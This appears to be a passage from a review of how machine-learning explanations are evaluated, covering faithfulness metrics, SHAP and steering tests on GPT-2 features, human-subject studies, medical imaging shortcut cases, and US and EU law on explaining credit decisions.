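Shanklin and colleagues use one small model to show that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can each rank a different explanation best. The model has four on/off features and outputs 20 when all are on. Turning off feature 1, 2, 3 or 4 alone lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 or 1, respectively. The output is 1 with only features 1 and 2 on, 7 with only 2 and 3, 6 with only 3 and 4, and 5 with only 1 and 4. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness require a rationale, which here is each explanation's two highest-ranked features.

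| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

The first explanation exactly predicts the effect of removing any single feature, but it has the worst sufficiency because features 1 and 2 contribute almost nothing to the output without the others. No feature in this model lowers the output, so the conflict doesn't depend on strange behaviour such as two features cancelling each other out.

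To explain why the scores differ, Shanklin and colleagues write each one as a combination of three choices:

faithfulness = aggregate, over the chosen comparisons, of the assessment of each comparison

The comparisons are the altered inputs on which the model runs. The assessment determines which response counts in the explanation's favour, and the aggregation combines the assessments into one number. They rewrite eight existing scores in this form without changing how any of them ranks explanations, and the same construction covers deletion. These are six of the nine:

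| Score | Comparisons | Assessment | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Random changes to the input | Predicted change should match the actual one | Mean squared error |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced by a baseline | Sets with higher total scores should cause larger drops | Correlation |
| Comprehensiveness | Input without the rationale | Output should fall | One value |
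| Sufficiency | Input with only the rationale | Output should stay high | One value |
| Deletion | Inputs without the top-ranked features, in growing sets | Output should be low | Mean over the steps |
| Insertion | Inputs with the top-ranked features restored, in growing sets | Output should be high | Mean over the steps |

ROAR doesn't fit this form because it changes the model as well as the input.

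Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the scores measure different quantities. An explanation that names the word "dull" could mean that the prediction requires that word or that the word alone is enough to produce it, and the two claims require different tests. They therefore argue that researchers should choose a score based on how people will use the explanation, and they work through the example of notices that lenders send to refused applicants.

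I find this persuasive for comprehensiveness and sufficiency, where the film review shows that both answers are correct. I am less sure about the fill-in. If a method scores better than another with grey patches but worse with noise, the reversal might reflect two different claims about the model or just an error caused by unfamiliar images. Shanklin and colleagues leave this open.

Scores can also depend more on the data than on the method. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues, 2026) applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and single-feature ablation to 32 datasets. A dataset's complexity and the distribution of its features seemed to influence the scores most. A good deletion score on one dataset is therefore weak evidence that a method will do well on another.

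### Checking attribution scores against steering

The same idea applies to learned features inside a network. Changing a feature that an attribution method scores highly should have a large effect on the output. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested this with a sparse autoencoder for layer 7 of GPT-2 Small.

They trained two probes, one linear and one a small neural network, to predict from the autoencoder's features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They used SHAP, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input to score how much each feature contributed to a probe's prediction, and averaged the scores over 2,000 sentences. They then steered GPT-2 by raising the activations of 116 features, one at a time, and measured how each change affected its preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next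 word.

The table shows rank correlations between the attribution scores and the effects of steering. The importance correlations compare their sizes, and the direction correlations also include their signs. An asterisk marks results that remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

| Scores | Importance | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, linear probe | 0.256* | −0.054 |
| Weights of the linear probe | 0.096 | 0.410* |
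| SHAP, neural probe | 0.279* | −0.157 |
| Integrated Gradients, neural probe | 0.278* | −0.046 |
| Gradient × input, neural probe | 0.197 | −0.031 |

(For the linear probe, Integrated Gradients and gradient × input give the same scores as SHAP.)

SHAP therefore gave some indication of which features mattered, but no significant indication of whether a feature pushed GPT-2 towards "wonderful" or "awful". On the neural probe, the three attribution methods agreed with each other much better, with correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they found the features that affect the model.

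The result is less damaging to SHAP than it first appears, because the attribution scores explain the probe, while steering measures the effect on GPT-2's output. If the probe uses a feature that GPT-2 ignores when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful", SHAP can be right about the probe and still fail this test.

Averaging also removes most of the information about direction. For the linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is

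w × (mean activation in the test sentences − mean activation in the background sentences)

where w is the probe's weight for the feature. Both sets of sentences come from the same collection, so the two means are nearly equal and the sign of their difference is largely chance. If w is 2 and the means are 0.30 and 0.31, the score is −0.02, although the feature counts as evidence for a positive review. The probe's weights don't have this problem, which may be why they did better on direction.

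SHAP scores for single sentences avoid this cancellation, and they predicted the direction of ablation's effects better than the averaged scores did. Their correlations with the signed effects were still low among features active in the sentence, at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural one.

Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. After they added a clause with a clear sentiment, SHAP could distinguish features whose activations had changed from randomly chosen ones, with a score of 0.79, where guessing gives 0.5. After they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the score was 0.52. They suggest that a deletion changes many features slightly, so no single feature stands out.

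## Experiments with people

A faithful explanation doesn't help much if people misread it, so some researchers test explanations on people. They can measure whether an explanation helps people predict a model's outputs, find the model's faults, or correctly decide whether to follow or overrule it. Many studies also ask people how much they like or trust an explanation, but a high rating doesn't mean that the explanation helped them do any of these things.

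People's accuracy on the task can also be misleading. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 yes/no questions correctly, and people follow it 70% of the time whether it is right or wrong. They get 62 answers right, 56 by following the model when it is right and 6 by rejecting its answer when it is wrong. If an explanation raises the rate at which they follow the model to 95% in both cases, they get 76 + 1 = 77 right. Their accuracy rises by 15 points, although they are no better at telling good predictions from bad ones. Researchers studying reliance therefore have to report the cases where the model is wrong separately.

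### The husky and wolf classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues tested whether LIME helps people find a fault in a classifier. They deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 more photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. They first saw ten predictions without explanations. Eight were correct. In the other two, the classifier had labelled a husky on snow as a wolf and a wolf without snow as a husky. The researchers asked whether the students trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the same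 questions. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether each student had identified snow or the background as a possible cue.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

No comparison group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so a second look may account for some of the change. The fault was also unusually easy to spot, because snow is a visible region with a familiar name and accounted for both errors.

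In a second experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues asked people without expertise in machine learning to choose between two classifiers of texts about Christianity and atheism. One, the newsgroup classifier that relied on cues such as message headers, scored 94.0% on newsgroup posts but only 57.3% on websites about religion. The other, trained after the researchers had removed many of those cues, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. People who compared explanations of the classifiers' predictions for a few posts were good at picking the second classifier, although the first scored higher on the usual test. In a third experiment, similar participants deleted words that looked irrelevant, and classifiers retrained without those words did better on the websites.

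### Predicting a model's output

Someone who understands a model should be able to predict what it will do, a task researchers call simulation. In forward simulation, people predict the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input and its output, then predict the output for an altered version of that input.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, designed both tests to prevent people from succeeding without understanding the model. For example, LIME's explanation includes an estimated probability, so anyone who sees it for a test input can read off the answer. In their forward test, participants studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its outputs for new inputs. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and repeated their predictions. The model was wrong on half of the test inputs, so guessing the true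 label didn't help.

The 32 participants were undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They gave 2,166 responses about models that classified film reviews as positive or negative and people's incomes as above or below $50,000. Besides LIME and anchors, the study included a prototype method, which shows the most similar stored example, and a decision boundary method, which shows a series of edits that reverses the prediction. A composite explanation combined all four. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals and significant results in bold:

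| Method | Film reviews | Income | Forward tests | Counterfactual tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 1.0 ± 9.6 | **11.3 ± 8.8** | 5.7 ± 9.1 | 5.3 ± 10.6 |
| Anchors | 1.7 ± 9.4 | 5.0 ± 8.6 | 0.9 ± 10.5 | 5.7 ± 7.9 |
| Prototype | 3.7 ± 9.7 | 1.7 ± 10.1 | −2.6 ± 9.6 | **9.5 ± 8.6** |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 ± 13.3 | 5.3 ± 10.1 | −0.9 ± 11.9 | 2.5 ± 11.6 |
| Composite | 3.8 ± 11.1 | 0.3 ± 10.3 | −2.1 ± 8.5 | 7.4 ± 9.4 |

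The first two columns and the last two divide the same responses differently. Only two of the 20 estimates are significant, and chance alone would produce about one. Every participant saw explanations in the second round, so practice could also have contributed to the gains. But most of the intervals include improvements of ten points or more, so the study doesn't show that the other methods are useless.

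An accurate explanation can fail to help people predict a model's output. In one test item, the model had classified a review containing the word "bittersweet" as positive, and the anchor explanation was that single word. Participants then had to predict the output for a version in which "teary" replaced "bittersweet" and two other words had changed. The anchor applied only to reviews containing "bittersweet", so it gave them no information about the new version, which the model classified as negative.

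Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. These ratings did not predict whether participants would get the counterfactual question right. For film reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The composite explanations were among the highest rated, although they produced no clear improvement.

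### Readable models and unusual cases

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested whether people make better use of a model when it is interpretable. In four pre-registered experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated apartment prices with the help of a linear model. The model used either two features or eight, and some participants saw its weights while others saw only its predictions. All versions made the same predictions on typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

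If the model predicts a price m, a participant guesses that it will predict u_m, and the participant's own final estimate is u_a, then

simulation error = |m − u_m|, deviation = |m − u_a|

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the weights of the two-feature model had the lowest simulation error. However, their own estimates for typical apartments were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Participants would have made better estimates if they had followed the model more closely, because it was more accurate than they were.

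The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, whatever the number of bedrooms, so its prediction was far too high. People who could see the weights corrected this error less than people who could not. A second experiment with lower prices gave the same result.

The harm disappeared in the third experiment, in which people estimated all the prices before seeing the model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the display of weights had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms, so in a fourth experiment they showed some participants a message that the apartment was unusual. Readable weights again made people less likely to correct the error when there was no message, but made no significant difference when there was one.

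People who can predict a model's output may therefore still miss its mistakes. But the researchers found the fault by reading the weights, which showed them that extra bathrooms would mislead the model. Readable weights can help people look for faults even if they distract people who are estimating a price. The study covered only one simple model and one domain, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

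### Visual explanations

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested four visual explanation methods in 19 studies with 50 participants each. Grad-CAM explains an ordinary network, while the other three methods are classifiers with built-in explanations. BagNet adds up evidence from small image regions, and ProtoPNet and ProtoTree compare parts of the image with patches from training photographs.

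In the agreement task, participants saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct one, so guessing would score 25%. The researchers hid the names of the classes so that people had to use the explanations. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Method | Believed a correct prediction | Believed a wrong prediction | Picked the correct class when the model was right | Picked the correct class when the model was wrong |
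|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | – |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | – |

With Grad-CAM, people believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. Kim and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, but no group judged the predictions without explanations, so the study can't show that the explanations increased belief. The test in the last column is also demanding, because if a network gives the highest score to the wrong class, a faithful map may well make the correct class look less convincing.

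The study supports the more limited conclusion that these explanations gave people little help in recognising errors. The maps' scores on automatic measures of object location were also almost unrelated to people's confidence in the predictions. Even so, participants said they would choose a model without explanations only if it were 6.2 to 10.9 percentage points more accurate. They rated their own understanding lower after learning how well they had done.

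*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that Kim and colleagues, in HIVE, hid the activation values that prototype models use to reach a decision and asked participants to rate vague qualities on too fine a scale. Kim and colleagues had simplified the displays because pilot participants found the full explanations too complex. The results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree therefore apply to simplified versions of their explanations.

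### Clinicians and biased models

Professionals might use explanations better than online volunteers do. Jabbour and others tested this in a 2023 *JAMA* study with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was a cause. They diagnosed two cases alone and six with predictions from a model, which was deliberately biased in three of the six. The researchers randomly assigned about half of the clinicians to see heatmaps with the predictions.

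| Help from the model | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heatmaps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmaps | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps reduced the harm from the biased model by 2.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may have helped somewhat, but the interval rules out a benefit large enough to cancel the harm.

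The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes one biased model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted areas of low bone density, and a clinician had to infer that the model was using bone density as a sign of age to discover the fault. The students in the husky study only had to notice snow. They were also answering questions about the classifier, whereas the clinicians were trying to diagnose a patient.

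### Trials and meta-analyses since 2025

The best recent evidence on whether explanations improve decisions comes from *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, in which Haag (2026) pooled 27 articles on classification tasks in a meta-analysis. People performed better with a model and explanations than with no help, in comparisons with 4,589 participants. When both groups had the model's predictions and only one had explanations, in comparisons with 7,706 participants, the explanations added only a small gain. Studies with a higher risk of bias reported larger gains, so the true benefit may be even smaller. The type of explanation (feature attributions, counterfactuals or similar examples) made no significant difference.

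*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) found that predictions tended to help people but that explanations added no specific benefit. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% with a model's predictions. Adding SmoothGrad maps raised it to 88.5%, but this further increase wasn't significant. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

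A stricter test compares people and a model working together with whichever of them is better alone. The meta-analysis *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) found that the combinations did worse on average. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which uses AI agents to keep such a meta-analysis up to date, puts the difference at −0.35 standard deviations. People can still improve with a model's help when the combination does worse than the model alone. For example, advice from a model that is right 90% of the time might raise a person's accuracy from 70% to 85%.

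In *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) argue that the experiments gave people too little chance to learn. They re-analysed the 74 studies behind the 2024 result and found that only ten had conditions in which people were told the correct answer after each case. With explanations but no such feedback, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, they did better by 0.30, although the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero.

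The idea is plausible, because people can't learn which explanations accompany mistakes unless they find out when the model was wrong. But none of the 74 studies varied feedback experimentally, so other differences between the studies could account for the result. Feedback may also fail to prepare people for rare cases. In the first apartment experiment, participants learned the true prices of ten training apartments, and those who saw the weights still did worse on the unusual apartment.

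The newer work therefore refines the earlier findings without overturning them. Explanations seem to help a little on average, and feedback is the most promising suggestion for making them more helpful.

### Lay participants, short tasks and trust

Many of these experiments used participants who knew little about machine learning or the task. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that bird experts would have been better judges of bird classifiers. But task expertise doesn't seem to be enough, since clinicians and neurosurgeons gained little from saliency maps. Knowledge of machine learning may matter more for finding faults, but no experiment described here compared people with and without that knowledge on the same faulty model.

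The tasks were also short. According to Berger and colleagues, participants in the 74 studies typically completed one session, with a median of 30 cases and no practice. A doctor who uses the same system for a year might learn more about its weaknesses, or might stop checking its explanations. But artificial tasks allow tight control. The apartment study could isolate the effect of readable weights only because everyone saw the same apartments and predictions.

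Another common objection is that explanations make people trust a model more without making their judgments more accurate. The evidence for this is mixed. *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025) cites a study in which feature-based explanations tended to increase reliance on a model when it was wrong. In the first apartment experiment, people reported more confidence in the readable two-feature model than in the eight-feature black box, but they didn't follow it more closely. In the second, the difference in confidence was not significant. In the husky study, people rightly trusted the model less after seeing the explanations. Explanations can therefore lower trust when they expose an obvious fault, but they can't be relied on to do so.

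### Judging units and learned features

People can also test explanations of a network's parts. In 2021, Borowski and others introduced a test in which participants saw images that activated a unit strongly and images that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. This is stricter than asking whether a label fits the unit's top images. Zimmermann and others later applied the test to 80 units from each of nine vision models and concluded that more capable models were not necessarily easier to interpret.

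Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this test. They replaced the strongly activating images with images from the middle of the unit's range, which reveal almost nothing about what it responds to. People should then have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer called ViT-B/32, because they could still eliminate the image that looked more like the weakly activating ones. In the original study, people had scored 83% for ResNet-50 and 80% for ViT-B/32. Relative to the new baselines, the score for ViT-B/32 was higher.

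Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests that did not require participants to choose between images. They trained sparse autoencoders on six vision transformers and selected the learned features that mattered most to predictions on 559 ImageNet photographs. For each feature, participants saw a synthetic image, nine photographs that strongly activated it, and heatmaps showing where it was active. They then either clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to be active, or described the feature in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

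The score for a click depends on p, the share of the new photograph's heatmap with lower values than the place clicked, and on p_μ, the corresponding share for the heatmap's mean value. For clicks above the mean,

score = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − p_μ) ÷ (1 − p_μ)

If the mean is higher than 70% of the map and the click is higher than 85%, the score is 0.75. A click exactly at the mean scores 0.5, which represents chance. The table shows these scores multiplied by 100, along with how similar different people's descriptions of a feature were and how confident people felt about them on a scale from 1 to 5:

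| Model | Training | Click score | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled images | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Images without labels | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Images without labels | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Images with text | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Images with text | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

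The last four are foundation models, which developers train for use in many tasks. All four had less interpretable features than ViT-B, the model of the same size trained on labelled images. People were most confident about DINOv2, although its features had the lowest click score and the least agreement, so confidence was a poor guide here too.

Features that were active in small, well-defined areas were easier to interpret. Across the six models, the correlation between how localized the features were and the click score was 0.91. The click test may favour localized features because they give people a clear place to click, but models with more localized features also did better on the descriptions.

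Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to how well a model performs, but the evidence for this is weaker. The correlation between click scores and ImageNet accuracy was −0.48, and with only six models a correlation must exceed about 0.81 in size to be significant. The study shows that a more capable model can have less interpretable features, but it is too small to rule out a general trade-off between performance and interpretability.

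## Explanations in medicine, lending and law

*Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (Bhatt and others, 2020) reports, from interviews with people at organisations that used explanation methods, that most deployments served engineers debugging a model rather than the people its decisions affected. A doctor instead wants to know whether to believe a particular prediction, and a rejected loan applicant wants to know why the lender refused.

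### COVID-19 classifiers for chest X-rays

The best-known medical example is about debugging. In 2020, researchers published many neural networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 accurately in chest X-rays. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way and found that they relied heavily on spurious cues.

The training data made this almost inevitable. The positive images came from a collection of 408 X-rays, many cropped from figures in scientific papers, and the negative images from a collection of 112,120 X-rays taken at one American hospital. Any systematic difference between the two collections therefore predicted the label perfectly.

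The networks did well on new images from the same collections, but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues checked other possible reasons for the drop. Simpler networks did no better, and the drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in it.

The drop showed that something was wrong but not which cues the networks used, so the researchers computed saliency maps with expected gradients, the version of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baseline images. Some maps highlighted the lungs, while others highlighted arrows, the corners of the image, the diaphragm, or the laterality marker, a label on the X-ray that marks the patient's left or right side.

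They also trained an image generator to turn negative X-rays into positive ones and vice versa. The generator changed how opaque the lungs looked, as the disease does, but it also added or removed laterality markers and altered the edges of the image. The classifiers consistently assigned the altered images to the new class, so the generator must have changed most of the features they relied on.

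Finally, the researchers edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the laterality markers of a positive and a negative image, the log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image (multiplying the odds by about a million) and fell by 5.63 for the positive one (dividing the odds by about 280). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. Only four raised the negative image's score more than the marker swap did, and none lowered the positive image's score more. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the log odds by 6.57.

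These figures come from individual images, but the edits are much stronger evidence than the saliency maps alone, because changing the cues that the maps highlighted changed the prediction.

Testing at another hospital can also miss a spurious cue if the cue works there too. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, at both new hospitals and the original ones. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both hospitals, a network could use sex as a cue and still pass the external test. Collecting all the images in one region didn't prevent the problem. Networks trained on the Spanish data also did well on new images from the same sources and badly on images from the two collections used to train the first networks.

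The researchers audited hundreds of networks, according to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. Janizek told the magazine that changing the data made a large difference, while the choice of architecture made little. *The pitfalls of using open data to develop deep learning solutions* (2021) describes a similar pattern in three other COVID-19 classifiers. Their performance fell steeply on outside data, and a clinical review of 500 Grad-CAM maps found that they often highlighted bones and soft tissue instead of the lungs.

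### Saliency maps and radiologists' markings

In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) tested whether seven saliency methods point to the same places on chest X-rays as radiologists do. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Three other radiologists outlined the same findings to provide a human standard for judging the saliency methods.

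Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but on average its overlap with the reference outlines (measured by IoU) was 26.6% lower than the second group of radiologists'. Its brightest point fell inside the reference outline 29.4% less often than the point the radiologists chose. The gap was largest for lung lesions, and for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared in several places. For two findings, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference outlines more than the radiologists' outlines did.

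When a saliency map matches radiologists' annotations poorly, either the model or the map may be at fault. Saporta and colleagues' network was excellent at detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, yet the brightest point of the map fell on the device only 35.7% of the time. The network may have used something that usually accompanies a device, or Grad-CAM may have highlighted the wrong region. Agreement with radiologists measures the map's plausibility, so it can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

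Some newer results are more favourable. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), Grad-CAM maps had an average IoU of 0.72 with radiologists' outlines of lesions on 912 CT images. Three radiologists read the images without the maps and then with them, and their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9%. However, some of the improvement may have come from reading the same images a second time.

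*PulmoX-Net* (2026) reports that clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for a chest X-ray classifier and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5, but saw attention to image artifacts in 9% of them. All 100 maps were for correct predictions, so the review did not test whether a map would help a doctor notice a wrong prediction.

### Spotting errors at a new hospital

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) trained a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer on X-rays from one American hospital, then tested both there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models flagged were false alarms, so a reliable warning of errors would have been valuable.

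For each flag, they measured how strongly the map concentrated on the chest:

enrichment = share of the map's total score inside the chest ÷ share of the image that the chest covers

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the score, the enrichment is 1.5. If maps can expose errors, correct flags should tend to have higher enrichment than false ones. The table shows how often a randomly chosen correct flag from the convolutional network scored higher than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would give 50%. Confidence is the distance between the model's output and its threshold for flagging a finding.

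| Test site | Enrichment of the Grad-CAM map | Model's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 48.4% | 64.6% |
| Stanford | 48.7% | 60.7% |
| Hanoi | 61.8% | 68.5% |

Enrichment was useful only in Hanoi, and confidence was more useful there. Keeping the half of the Hanoi flags with the highest confidence lowered the share of false alarms from 56.6% to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment lowered it to 50.3%. For the transformer, enrichment performed about as well as guessing everywhere.

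Chapagai and colleagues then combined enrichment with two measures of confidence, using data from the training hospital to set the weights. Adding enrichment made no meaningful difference at most sites and made the error detector worse in Hanoi. Flags with more concentrated maps had been slightly more likely to be wrong at the training hospital, so enrichment received a negative weight, but in Hanoi such flags were less likely to be wrong.

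Part of the problem is that a Grad-CAM map may provide no independent evidence that a class score is right. DenseNet-121 computes the score by averaging each channel over the image and adding up the weighted averages. Before Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, the values in its map therefore add up to the same score, apart from a constant. The map shows how much each part of the image contributed to that score.

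Enrichment is also a coarse measure, since a map can have the same value whether it highlights the correct lung or the wrong one. A doctor might notice that mistake, but in the *JAMA* trial, showing clinicians heatmaps did not clearly reduce the harm from biased models.

### The reasons a US lender must give

In the United States, a lender that refuses an application must send the applicant an adverse action notice with the "principal reasons" for the refusal. This requirement comes from 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, and Regulation B sets out the details. Shanklin and colleagues use these notices as a case study of what makes an explanation faithful enough for a particular purpose.

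Under the official interpretation of Regulation B, the lender's stated reasons must accurately describe factors it actually considered or scored, and it may not leave out a principal reason. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, or use any particular method to choose the reasons. In the interpretation's two examples, the lender names the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below the average, either for all applicants or for those at or just above the passing score.

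In 2022, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau confirmed that the duty applies in full when creditors use complex algorithms. It withdrew that guidance in 2025, but the statute and the official interpretation remain in force. A 2026 rule removed one test for discrimination from Regulation B without changing the duty to send notices.

Researchers at Wells Fargo proposed using Shapley values to choose the reasons, and the bank later filed a patent application for the method. The method first groups related input features into factors an applicant can understand, such as credit history. It then compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and divides the difference in their log odds of default among the factors. The notice names the factors with the largest shares.

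The reference profile can change the notice. Suppose each late payment adds 1.5 to the log odds of default, and each percentage point of the credit limit in use adds 0.05. An applicant has two late payments and uses 80% of the limit. Relative to a barely approved person with no late payments who uses 60%, the applicant's late payments add 3 to the log odds and credit use adds 1. Relative to a very strong applicant with no late payments who uses 10%, late payments still add 3, but credit use adds 3.5 and becomes the first reason.

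Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be close to the approval line, because the notice is supposed to explain why the lender refused the application and where it fell short of approval. This argument is persuasive, although the law doesn't require such a reference, and the official interpretation also accepts a comparison with all applicants. The bank's procedure allows a reference close to the line, but its published illustration uses a favourable profile at the 75th percentile of each feature.

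Joint effects are harder to handle. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and high credit use raise the log odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Overdue debts alone add 3, and recent credit inquiries alone add 2.5.

| Factor | Shapley value | Fall in log odds if only this factor is corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 |
| High credit use | 2 | 4 |
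| Overdue debts | 3 | 3 |
| Recent inquiries | 2.5 | 2.5 |

A notice with two reasons would name overdue debts and inquiries. If the applicant is 3.5 above the limit for approval, correcting an error in the credit use figure would be enough to get the loan, but the notice gives no reason to check that figure. Correcting the record of overdue debts would not be enough.

Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone has the same weakness as occlusion. If either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty, correcting only one does not remove the penalty, so the ranking leaves out both. Shanklin and colleagues therefore leave open how a lender should rank factors with joint effects. Even if a bank calculates its Shapley values correctly, that does not by itself show that the factors with the largest values are the "principal reasons".

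### The right to an explanation in Europe

European law gives more weight to whether the applicant can understand and contest the decision. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her as not creditworthy. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such automated decisions. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also disclosed a score that indicated very good credit, which contradicted the assessment behind the refusal.

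In February 2025, the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that it could be appropriate to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

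That suggestion resembles a counterfactual explanation. In the American credit example, such an explanation would show that lower credit use alone would have led to approval, which the Shapley-based notice leaves out.

The ruling also provides a way to check explanations that involve trade secrets. A company that claims the information is secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law can't exclude access as a general rule whenever a trade secret is involved. An authority that sees the real calculation could find a contradiction like the one in this case, which the customer might be unable to prove.

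Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. An organisation that uses certain high-risk AI systems must explain a system's role in a decision, and the decision's main elements, to anyone the decision significantly affects. According to *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, this right also covers decisions in which a human took part, whereas the GDPR's rule on automated decisions covers only those made solely by automated means.

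The date from which people can use this right is less clear. In July 2026, the European Parliament and the Council adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed parts of the Act. According to the National Law Review, the start date of the rules for credit assessment and several other high-risk uses moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* gives a date of 2 August 2028 for medical devices.

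Under the amended text in *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, because it is not in the chapter that contains the postponed rules. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules defining which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. It is therefore uncertain whether a refused borrower can already rely on Article 86.

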